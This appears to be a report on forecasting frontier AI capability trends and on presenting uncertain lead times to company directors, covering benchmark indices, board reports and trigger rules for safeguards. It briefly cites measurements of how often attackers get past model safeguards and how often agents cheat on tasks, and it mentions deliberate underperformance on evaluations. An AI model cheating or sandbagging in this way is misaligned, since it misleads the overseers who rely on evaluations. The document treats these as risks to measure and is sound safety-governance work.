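At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A company that relied on a single benchmark where scores rise as fast as on ARC-AGI would therefore need a new one almost every year.

Epoch AI jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, and publishes a 90% range for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

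In data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 15 points a year after that date and 8 before it. The recent rate barely changed between the two analyses, which makes the ECI a steadier reference than AISI's series.

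Epoch AI also publishes a weekly forecast of the next record score, based on record-setting models up to June 2026. For November 12, the central forecast was 168.0, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's November 11 newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend, or five months ahead of it, and at the edge of the range. Epoch AI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. One model this far above the trend would be weak evidence that the trend has changed. But GPT-6 Astra had also been more than three points above it in September, so a company should probably assume a slightly faster pace than 14 points a year.

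A company can use the same data to check whether its own progress is unusual. For example, Anthropic's score rose from 141.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% range for that rate is about 13 to 19 points, so Anthropic's progress over that period was compatible with the general trend. In its April study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI noted that more frequent releases alone can make progress look faster. A company that has started releasing models more often should also compare its best score with the trend on fixed dates.

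### Gray Swan's tracker and tests of single models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, contains 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. It mostly measures safeguards and conduct, not capability. Its chemical and biological benchmarks record how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt, and another benchmark records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's failed in 6.2%. A model with strong safeguards would score well on this test even if it knew little about biological weapons, so the scores don't show how capable a model is.

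The tracker therefore can't provide a lead time, but a company could still check its key control indicators against it. If the company's own testers report that attackers almost never succeed and Gray Swan finds otherwise, directors have good reason to ask why the results differ.

Some outside testers publish comparisons of two models rather than a longer series. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a cyber suite based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The difference is almost six times its standard error, so chance variation across tasks would not explain it. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so directors should not treat it as fully independent of management's own evidence.

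The main outside sources compare as follows:

| | AISI cyber time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | Gray Swan tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Length of cyber tasks that models complete | General ability | Mostly safeguards and conduct |
| Since when | Models from early 2023 | Models from early 2023 | Attack contests since September 2024 |
| Number of models | More than 30 by late 2025, across all of AISI's tests | More than 200, of which 13 determine the current trend | 78 reports |
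| Published uncertainty | 95% range for each model | 90% range for each model and for the forecast | None on the headline figures |
| Independence | Government body, which needs companies' cooperation for early access | Research group with public code | Company that writes and runs its own tests |
| Unreleased models | Tests some | Mostly released models | Tests models as they come out |

The ECI is largely independent, but Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and that some DeepMind safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI owns and runs the index. Anyone can rerun the index's code, which protects directors better than a statement of independence.

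### What the outside series miss

Public trend data usually comes out too late to warn a company about its own next model. AISI published its Zero Energy results for Astra on December 1. OpenAI had first warned about the model's cyber ability almost four months earlier, and had confirmed that it was Critical at launch, almost three months earlier.

The delay can also distort comparisons. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, while a company needs the in-house date to calculate lead time. If a company plots its model at an in-house date four months before release, the model will look nearly five ECI points further ahead of the public trend than it is. For this comparison, the company should use the planned release date.

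A reference series is also a weaker outside check for a company whose own models make up much of it. Of the 13 models that determine the ECI's current trend, ten came from OpenAI. OpenAI's directors would largely be comparing the company with itself, although someone else scored the models. Epoch AI publishes the data, so OpenAI could refit the trend line without its own models.

General capability indices don't measure dangerous capability either. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI has built a separate Cyber ECI from 34 cyber benchmarks, but rescales the results so that cyber ability rises at the same overall pace as general ability. A company can therefore use the Cyber ECI to spot a model that is unusually good at cyber tasks for its general level, or a new model that has jumped ahead, but not to tell whether cyber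 ability as a whole is growing faster than general ability or to calculate a cyber doubling time.

A highly specialised model could also score low on the general index while being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A low ECI for a model trained mainly for biology could therefore be falsely reassuring. High scores can also mislead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

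Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can infer from a chart's shape alone that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to mean the same anywhere on its scale, but accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. The objection is a good reason not to give much weight to small changes in slope. It matters less for a company that only wants to know which score corresponds to its threshold, because the company can check that relation directly near the threshold.

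Biology has the least public trend data. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022 and about 60% above them in 2025. The experts averaged 38%, so the best models were already at about 61%, and the series cannot go higher than a perfect score, which is 163% above the experts. The questions also measure knowledge rather than how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. AISI also reports progress on writing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but it covers models only up to October 2025 and withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. For a biological threshold, a company may have to rely almost entirely on its own results.

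Test suites also change. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that AISI's suite had 96 narrow cyber tasks by July 2026, but that AISI used only 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Eight of the 70 were at expert level, so solving one more or one fewer changes a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. The ECI has a milder version of this problem, because adding benchmarks can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. A company should save a dated copy of any series it shows to directors. Otherwise, it may later be unable to tell whether a change in the trend came from the models or from a revision to the index.

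### Linking a company's results to an outside series

A company can connect its own tests to an outside scale by testing models that already have outside scores:

1. It chooses several such models with a wide spread of ability, for example its own older models, rivals' public models and models with public weights.
2. It runs them all on its own tasks with the same prompts, tools and token budget.
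3. It fits a line or curve that relates the two sets of results.
4. It leaves out each model in turn and checks how well the others predict its result.

Suppose the company in the example series, whose threshold is a 128-hour horizon, gets these results:

| Model | Horizon on the company's tasks | Outside index score |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 hours | 155 |
| Previous model | 8 hours | 160 |
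| Latest model | 16 hours | 165 |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to five index points. This figure is invented, but Epoch AI found roughly the same relation between the ECI and METR's horizons when it launched the index. The 128-hour threshold is three doublings away, so it corresponds to a score of 180, 15 points above the current one. At 14 points a year, that would take about 13 months, close to the 12 months the company calculated from its own trend.

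Now suppose a rival releases a model that scores 171. The link implies a horizon of about 37 hours on the company's tasks (16 × 2^(6/5) ≈ 37). If the company expects its next model to match the rival's, it learns before releasing that model that the score would be only nine points short of the threshold, which is under eight months of progress.

The estimate depends heavily on the link. If each doubling takes four points, the threshold is at 177 and the gap is about five months. If each takes six, the threshold is at 183 and the gap is about ten months. An error of three points in the rival's score, which is typical of the published ranges for recent models, moves the date by two and a half months in either direction. A company with only a few linking models should use the result to check its own lead time, not to replace it.

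Some published results can serve as a trial of the method. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results for three models that also have ECI scores:

| Model | ECI (90% range) | Pass rate on AISI's expert-level tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7) | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6 to 158.4) | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) | 71.4% |

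The two measures rank the models in the same order. An S-shaped curve fitted to the three models implies that pass rates would rise from 20% to 80% over about eight ECI points, or roughly seven months of progress. But the models are less than three ECI points apart, and each one's range is wider than that. If GPT-5.5's true score were 161, which is within its range, the same rise would take about 15 points, or more than a year. The company needs models with ECI scores further apart to get a usable link between the two measures.

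Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index are not directly comparable with the public ones. According to *Epoch AI*, an entry in an unofficial guide to Anthropic's model card, the company added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, but too few results connect the two sets.

Refusals make linking harder for cyber tests. AISI tested Astra with the model's safeguards disabled, but a company usually can't test a rival's model that way. AISI found that refusals hardly affected its tests of two recent models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so these make good links for the lower and middle parts of the scale. They trail the best closed models by four to seven months on AISI's tests, so the company needs its own recent models for the top.

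A simpler method is to match models instead of converting scores. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, putting it four months behind. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, putting it almost seven months behind. A company can express its own position in months this way, without assuming that points on any scale are equal in size. If its new model beats every other model it can test, there is no match, so the company would know that it was ahead of the public frontier but not by how many months.

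## How should an uncertain forecast be shown to directors?

Companies have to present lead times to directors, many of whom are not statisticians. Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range does little harm to trust and can improve decisions, but that people often misread what the range means or how wide it is. Most participants were members of the public and none of the experiments tested directors of AI companies, so a company should try out its format on its own directors before relying on it.

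### Do ranges reduce trust?

Executives may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.5 for the single figure, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The drop with the range could have been due to chance.

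Across the four online experiments, verbal warnings reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as ranges did. Ranges barely affected trust in the people who produced the number. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made no significant difference to readers' trust.

Those numbers described the present, and people may react differently to forecasts. In a laboratory experiment, Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, found that participants gave less credence to inflation forecasts that showed a distribution than to single-number forecasts. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, found that their 1,600 participants initially followed a single-number forecast slightly more closely than one that showed uncertainty, but moved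 sharply away from it after it turned out wrong. Showing the uncertainty softened that reaction. The reaction to a miss matters more for directors, who will probably see one within a few meetings because recent AI forecasts have typically been off by about one doubling.

People may still pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, participants' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. In the example series, allowing for changes in the trend widens the range for the crossing date from 7–20 months to 5–28, and a director might treat the two ranges as much the same. But if the safeguards take seven months to build and work starts today, the chance that a model crosses the threshold before they are ready rises from about 2% to 10%. The company should therefore state that chance as well as the range.

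### Do ranges improve decisions?

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), 408 people decided when to leave for a bus. They earned money for time spent on something worthwhile, lost money for time spent waiting at the stop, and were late if they missed the bus. A board faces a similar choice because preparing too early wastes money and preparing too late is dangerous.

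Each participant saw one type of display and made up to 40 decisions, learning the result each time. The best display was a quantile dot plot, in which every dot stands for an equally likely outcome, so readers can estimate a probability by counting dots. By the end, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent. Curves showing cumulative probability did nearly as well.

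Forecasts written as sentences were less dependable. Participants read the chance that the bus would come at or after a stated time. They learned to decide fairly well when the researchers set that chance at 60% or 99%, but improved very little when it was 85%.

Directors would get far less practice than these participants, because a board that meets quarterly would need ten years to see 40 forecasts. A company could give them practice sooner with a short exercise using its old data, in which directors see a past forecast, decide whether to start work, and then learn what happened.

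### Common misreadings

People sometimes misunderstand what a range represents. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a forecast range for the day's high temperature, whose lower end some people take for the overnight low. The hurricane forecast cone is also often misread. It shows where the centre of the storm will probably go, and widens because later positions are harder to predict, but many people think the storm is growing or that places outside the cone are safe. A director could likewise take the early end of a 5-to-28-month range as the earliest possible date. A label such as "1 in 40 chance of an earlier crossing" would help to prevent this.

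People also misread forecasts shown without a range. In another part of their research, McMahon and colleagues showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, including economists, financial journalists and central bank staff. Half of the public participants thought that a plain forecast line showed little uncertainty, although it gave no information about uncertainty. Many people also misread a chart of nine forecasters' best guesses, taking agreement among the forecasters to mean that the outcome was fairly certain. A company whose three experts name similar dates therefore shouldn't present the spread of those dates as the uncertainty range.

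Dials are common on corporate dashboards, but experts rated them 3.4 on a seven-point scale of how easy a chart was to understand, compared with 5.8 for a line with shaded bands. The public also rated the dial lowest.

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. UN climate reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took it to mean something well below that. Putting the number next to the word brought readers' interpretations closer to the definition.

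Capability charts can also be hard to read because they usually have a logarithmic axis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers found that many people misread charts of deaths drawn this way. But a linear axis can be falsely reassuring when growth is exponential. In the example series, a model at 16 hours would appear at one eighth of the height of the 128-hour threshold. Eight months later, the trend would still be only halfway up, with four months left before it crossed the threshold. The main chart can avoid both problems by showing the number of months until the crossing, with the capability trend in an appendix.

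### The Bank of England's fan chart

The Bank of England has published its forecasts as fan charts in their current form since February 1996. In its inflation chart, a central line shows the forecast, and shaded bands spread out on either side to show how likely other outcomes are.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended dropping the charts. Aikman and Barwell write in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' responses, that he thought the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little useful information and got little public attention. He preferred that the Bank publish scenarios alongside the central forecast, each showing what would happen under different assumptions.

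The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Ben Bernanke's recommendations, but Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep its fan charts for now. The bands would reflect past forecast errors, and policymakers would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the bands by judgement.

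McMahon and colleagues tested different formats and found that fan charts were the best for showing both the central forecast and the uncertainty, which partly contradicts Bernanke. However, they showed the charts to people who were paid to study them, so they didn't test his complaint that the public ignores fan charts. That complaint matters less for a board, whose members have a duty to read their papers.

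Several economists also doubted that scenarios could replace the bands. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, thought the choice of scenarios would be even more ad hoc than the fan chart. David Aikman of King's Business School pointed out that anyone can check over many years how often inflation fell within each band, but it is unclear how to hold forecasters to account for scenarios. Ben Nabarro, an economist at Citi, said scenarios might make it easier for policymakers to avoid the main questions.

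In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the rate-setting committee, warned that removing the fan chart does not remove the uncertainty and may suggest false precision. Taylor blamed the chart's poor reputation mainly on its inputs, because the central forecast was sometimes wrong and the bands mixed statistics from past errors with ad hoc judgements. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank's forecast errors were persistently in the same direction.

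AI companies can learn from this history. Forecasts can be biased even when every result falls inside the range, and a run of results on the same side of the central line is a sign of this. Companies should also keep judgement separate from the statistical range, so that directors can see how much each contributes. And they should record a 50% range alongside the 95% one. After eight forecasts, a correct 95% range would most likely have no misses, but so would a range that was far too wide. A correct 50% range should have about four misses, which directors could compare with the actual number.

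### Showing when a model might cross the threshold

A line with an uncertainty band is the usual way to show a capability trend, but directors can't easily get a date from it. They have to find where each edge of the band meets the threshold and remember that the upper edge gives the earlier date. The time horizons on METR's chart are also hard to understand. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as reported by Newsroom America, people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are so complex.

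In April 2026, critics complained that METR's chart cut off the top of the error bar for Claude Opus 4.6. The bar ran up to 66 hours, and the central estimate was about 12. If that figure doubles every four months, a model at 66 hours would be almost 10 months closer to a threshold than one at 12, so the critics were right that cutting off the top hides the earliest dates the threshold might be crossed. If a company can't fit the whole bar on its chart, it should print the upper figure beside the bar.

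The critics also argued that METR's error bars were too wide to distinguish models that clearly differed in ability. This complaint is weaker, because comparing models task by task can still distinguish them when their error bars overlap.

A sentence such as "a 1 in 10 chance of crossing within 8.5 months" is easier to understand than a band, but the 8.5 months allows only for measurement error in the example series. Allowing for changes in the trend as well shortens it to about 7 months. The choice of 1 in 10 is also arbitrary, and the bus experiment suggests that such choices affect how well people decide. It is better to start from the date that matters to the board and give the probability of a crossing by then: "If work starts today, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready."

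A quantile dot plot allows directors to work out such probabilities for any date. The one below uses the example series and its wider range. Each of the 20 dots is a 5% chance. The last column puts the seven-month preparation time on the same scale:

| Months until a model crosses the threshold | Chance (one dot = 5%) | Latest start for safeguards to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | ●● | Already too late |
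| 7 to 10 | ●●●●● | Now |
| 10 to 13 | ●●●● | In 3 months |
| 13 to 16 | ●●●● | In 6 months |
| 16 to 19 | ●● | In 9 months |
| 19 to 22 | ● | In 12 months |
| 22 to 25 | ● | In 15 months |
| 25 to 28 | ● | In 18 months |

If directors put off the work for three months, the safeguards will be ready in month 10. Seven of the 20 dots fall before then, so the chance that the safeguards will be late is about one in three. Fernandes and colleagues found that people made slightly more consistent decisions with 50 dots than with 20, but 20 are easier to count and fit on one page.

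### A one-page report

Directors could get the dot plot at every quarterly meeting, with a short table under it. The decision comes first, so that they know what the numbers are for. This version continues the example series, and assumes that the board meets soon after the latest test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Start the seven-month safeguards programme now |
| Current level | 50% time horizon of 16 hours (95% range 8 to 32); the threshold is 128 hours |
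| Expected crossing | 12 months from now (95% range 5 to 28) |
| Chance of crossing before safeguards are ready | 10% if work starts now, 33% if it starts in 3 months, 57% if it starts in 6 months |
| What the range for the crossing date covers | Limited tasks and attempts, a trend line fitted to few models, and changes in the trend |
| What it leaves out | Weak elicitation: a twofold gap would bring the crossing 4 months closer. Disagreement about the threshold: experts' figures of 32 to 512 hours give central lead times of 4 to 20 months. Deliberate underperformance: no estimate |
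| Breaks in the series | Testers raised the token limit 8 months ago and retested two older models under the new limit |
| Last forecast | Predicted 14 hours for the latest model; the result was 16. The expected crossing moved from 16 months away to 12 |

The company should write ranges as this report does, with the central figure first and both ends in brackets. In one of their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that this format did not significantly reduce trust in the number, while a plus-or-minus figure or a range with no central estimate did. The word "estimated" alone did not convey any uncertainty.

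The row on omissions matters because it may contain the largest errors. The company can include some of them in the range once it has measured them. For example, ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in human completion times would widen METR's ranges for time horizons by 14%. Disagreement about the threshold is harder to include because it is partly about how much danger is acceptable. Directors should see each expert's figure, because an average would hide the disagreement.

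The last row needs a short explanation of what changed. Four months earlier, the company's model had a horizon of 8 hours and the company assumed a doubling time of five months, so it expected the crossing in 20 months. That date would now be 16 months away, but the new forecast is four months earlier. One month of the revision came from a stronger model than expected, and the other three came from shortening the doubling time to four months. Without this breakdown, directors might wonder why a two-hour miss moved the date by four months. Taylor explained a miss at the Bank in a similar way. UK inflation in April 2026 was 2.8%, against a February forecast of 2.0%, and energy prices accounted for almost all of the difference.

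An appendix could show several earlier forecasts. In *Building central bank credibility*, McMahon and Rholes found that people judge a forecaster largely on recent results, especially bad ones, and give too little credit for a long record of accuracy. Explaining the context can restore some credibility. The appendix is also the place for technical checks, such as the diagnostic plots that Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading alongside time horizons.

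### Do ranges give directors an excuse to wait?

A director who dislikes the cost of the safeguards could point out that the range extends to 28 months and suggest deciding next year. People tend to dislike deciding under uncertainty, and some respond by putting the decision off. If the company gave only the central date, the director couldn't quote the late end of the range.

However, a single date gives directors a better excuse to delay than a range does. Directors who know only the central date can reasonably conclude that they have five months to spare. If they use all five, there is an even chance that a model will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready. A range shows that risk. There is also some evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions of this kind. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played a city administrator facing possible bad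 weather, and those who saw the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions.

The report makes waiting harder to justify by showing that even a six-week delay would double the chance of being late, from about 10% to 21%. A short delay can still make sense, for instance if a new model's results are due and could change the estimate substantially. Whoever proposes a delay should explain what the company expects to learn and by when.

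However well a forecast is presented, directors still have to decide how much risk to accept. One director may be alarmed by a 10% chance of being late that another finds tolerable, so the board needs to agree in advance on what will trigger action. If directors then decide to wait, the minutes should record the probability they accepted and the date they will decide again.

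## Should action be triggered by the central estimate or the upper bound?

A board can agree to start work on safeguards when the central estimate of lead time falls to the time needed to prepare them, or earlier, when the low end of the lead-time range falls to that point. The low end corresponds to the upper bound on capability, so a board using it plans for a model that is more capable, or improving faster, than the central estimate. This is usually the better rule for severe harms, because a board that waits for the central estimate accepts an even chance that the safeguards will come too late. How much earlier to start depends on how much harm a late start would cause, which companies rarely state.

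### The two rules on one forecast

The central lead time in the example series is 12 months. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build, instead of the seven assumed so far. Under the central-estimate rule, the company waits because it seems to have three months to spare. An upper-bound rule might use the 10th percentile, the date by which there is a 1 in 10 chance that the threshold has been crossed. That date is 8.5 months away, too soon to finish the safeguards, so under this rule the company starts now.

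Even then, there is about a 14% chance that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. (On a logarithmic scale, nine months is 0.29 below the central estimate, or 1.07 standard deviations of 0.27.) If the company uses up its three spare months, the chance rises to 50%.

These figures allow only for measurement error. Allowing for changes in the trend as well raises the 14% to about 25% and brings the 10th percentile forward to about seven months. The central estimate stays at 12 months, so a company following it would still wait, however uncertain the forecast became. A twofold gap from weak elicitation, however, cuts the central estimate to eight months, so the company should start under either rule.

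### The cost-loss rule

People who use weather forecasts face a similar choice, and meteorologists have a standard method for it, the cost-loss rule. Suppose a council can grit its roads for $20,000, and ice on untreated roads would cost $200,000. Gritting costs C whatever the weather. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when:

C < p × L, or p > C/L

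The council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, although most of the time there will be no ice.

Gritting a road works the same night, but safeguards take months, so a board has to compare starting now with starting a month later. C is the cost of starting a month sooner, and p is the probability that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If that happens, the earlier start shortens the unprotected period by a month, and L is the loss this avoids. The company should start now if L is more than about seven times C when p is 14%, or more than four times C when p is 25%.

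The same arithmetic shows how high the stakes would have to be to justify each trigger:

| Work starts when the preparation time equals | Chance of being late | Loss that justifies this trigger | Start date in the example series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central lead time | 50% | 2 times the cost | In 3 months |
| 10th percentile | 10% | 10 times the cost | 3 weeks ago |
| Early end of the 95% range | 2.5% | 40 times the cost | 3 months ago |

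The start dates assume that the width of the range stays proportional to the lead time. A board that uses the central estimate in effect treats a month with a dangerous model and no safeguards as only twice as bad as paying for safeguards a month early. That might be reasonable for a minor threshold, but it is hard to defend for biological weapons.

### What a company would have to state

To apply the rule, a board needs a probability (p), a cost and a loss. Anthropic estimated in its May 2025 policy that its stronger security standard would occupy 5 to 10% of employees, which gives a partial figure for the cost. At an invented company with 2,000 staff who cost $500,000 a year each, those employees would cost about $4 million to $8 million a month. If p is 14%, the company should start now if it would lose more than roughly $30 million to $60 million from a month without safeguards.

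The loss is much harder to estimate, because nobody can currently estimate the chance of damage on the scale of $100 billion to within a factor of ten. If an unprotected month carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of that much damage, the expected loss is $100 million and the company should start, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million and it should wait.

Directors may not need to. If the company would hold the model back until its safeguards were ready, the main loss is a month's delay to a product, and managers can estimate that loss much better. For a flagship model, the delay alone could cost more than $60 million. This shortcut doesn't work for abilities that are dangerous during training and testing.

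Someone also has to decide whose losses count. Most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on people outside the company, so a board that counts only the company's losses will act too late. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set limits on such risks. They list three judgements that anyone setting a limit must make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these.

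Campos and colleagues point out that developers who state no limit still imply one through their choice of safeguards, though outsiders can rarely tell what it is. Directors can use the cost-loss rule to work it out. If management sees a 14% chance of being late and still wants to wait, it is treating the loss from being late as less than seven times the cost of acting now, and directors can ask whether management believes that.

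### Safety buffers and alert thresholds

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic built the margin into its tests by designing them to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried staff. Staff were to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods. The margin, which Anthropic dropped in 2024, was meant to cover a sixfold increase. If a model narrowly avoided triggering one round of tests, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next round, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold increase while staff ran the tests.

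If a model triggered a test before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including its chance of reaching the next level, so that executives or the board would know the risks.

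A buffer measured in compute runs out sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates doubled progress with effective compute that grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double speed. A sixfold buffer would last almost ten months at the first rate and almost five at the second. A company that needs nine months to prepare would be ready just in time in the first case and four months late in the second.

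Google DeepMind started with a similar scheme. In its May 2024 *FSF Technical Report*, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer to cover the gaps between tests. The April 2026 version of its framework requires a full assessment before Google first releases a new frontier model and before it releases an upgrade that might make the risk unacceptable. Google has kept its alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, Google may just move the alert threshold.

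These alerts have gone off more than once. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a model that set off the alert for one of Google's cyber levels without reaching the level itself. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold. An alert that comes before the critical level is working as intended. But once one model has set it off, directors can learn little from the next alert about how much of the buffer is left. They need an estimate of the remaining distance to the critical level, preferably in months.

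### Acting without proof in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Under its policy at the time, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The company acknowledged in a footnote that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a long time, even for models not demonstrably close to the threshold.

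Anthropic began putting the safeguards in place because of a forecast. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but that the company saw a growing risk that models due soon would. Anthropic switched the safeguards on when it could not rule out that an actual model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the safeguards require a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally block legitimate questions. The company said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Its current policy, however, commits it to maintaining or improving them, so a board should not assume that a precaution will be temporary.

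OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology but acknowledged having no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* were mixed. On 350 virology questions, the system did no better than earlier models. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.

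OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, so recent gains that might each look minor could together take a model across the threshold. This is a good argument, because a company that only compares each model with the one before could miss a threshold crossed in small steps. It is close to an argument from a trend, though OpenAI gave no growth rate or date.

Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Agent's safeguards included refusing dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

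Both companies were in effect using an upper bound, but neither attached a probability to it. One executive might say that a threshold "cannot be ruled out" when the chance of having crossed it is 1%, and another only when it is 20%. By the cost-loss rule, the first would be assuming that the loss is 100 times the cost of acting, and the second that it is five times.

### What if every model triggers action?

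A saturated test sets no upper bound on a model's ability, so a strict upper-bound rule would require the company to act on every new model. Something like this may already have begun in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence.

Repeating a rating costs fairly little once the safeguards exist. The next threshold is harder because its safeguards don't exist yet. A company can estimate an upper bound for it from other evidence, such as the trend before the test saturated, an outside index or expert judgement. It can also pay for longer tasks. At METR's minimum of $8,000 for one person to do a 160-hour task, timing three people on each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000. That is a small fraction of one month's cost for the hypothetical security programme, so a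 company can't easily cite expense as its reason for leaving its tests saturated.

### False alarms

People who hear many alarms that come to nothing tend to stop responding. An alarm triggered by a 10% chance of an early crossing will usually seem mistaken, even if the probability is exactly right. Three independent alarms would all pass without an early crossing 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and directors might then ignore the fourth. They also couldn't tell from experience whether the alarms were too sensitive, because it would take 29 uneventful alarms in a row, more than any board will see, to show at 95% confidence that the true chance was below 10%.

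But most of these alarms would be early rather than false. If models keep improving, the company will eventually need the safeguards anyway, so an alarm that comes five months early adds about five months of running expenses, not the cost of the whole programme. Directors should hear this before the first alarm, along with how often to expect an early one.

A threshold set in the wrong place can cause an outright false alarm. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic no longer thought those abilities required the safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Had the company already built the safeguards because of the old threshold, it would not have wasted much, because it activated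 ASL-3 seven months later over biological and chemical weapons.

### Ranges that are narrow only on paper

If the upper bound triggers spending, an executive who wants to avoid the spending has a reason to narrow the range. In the example series, the executive could easily do this by leaving out the error in the current horizon while keeping the error in the doubling time. The 10th percentile would then move from 8.5 months to 9.2, which is longer than the nine-month preparation time, so the company would wait.

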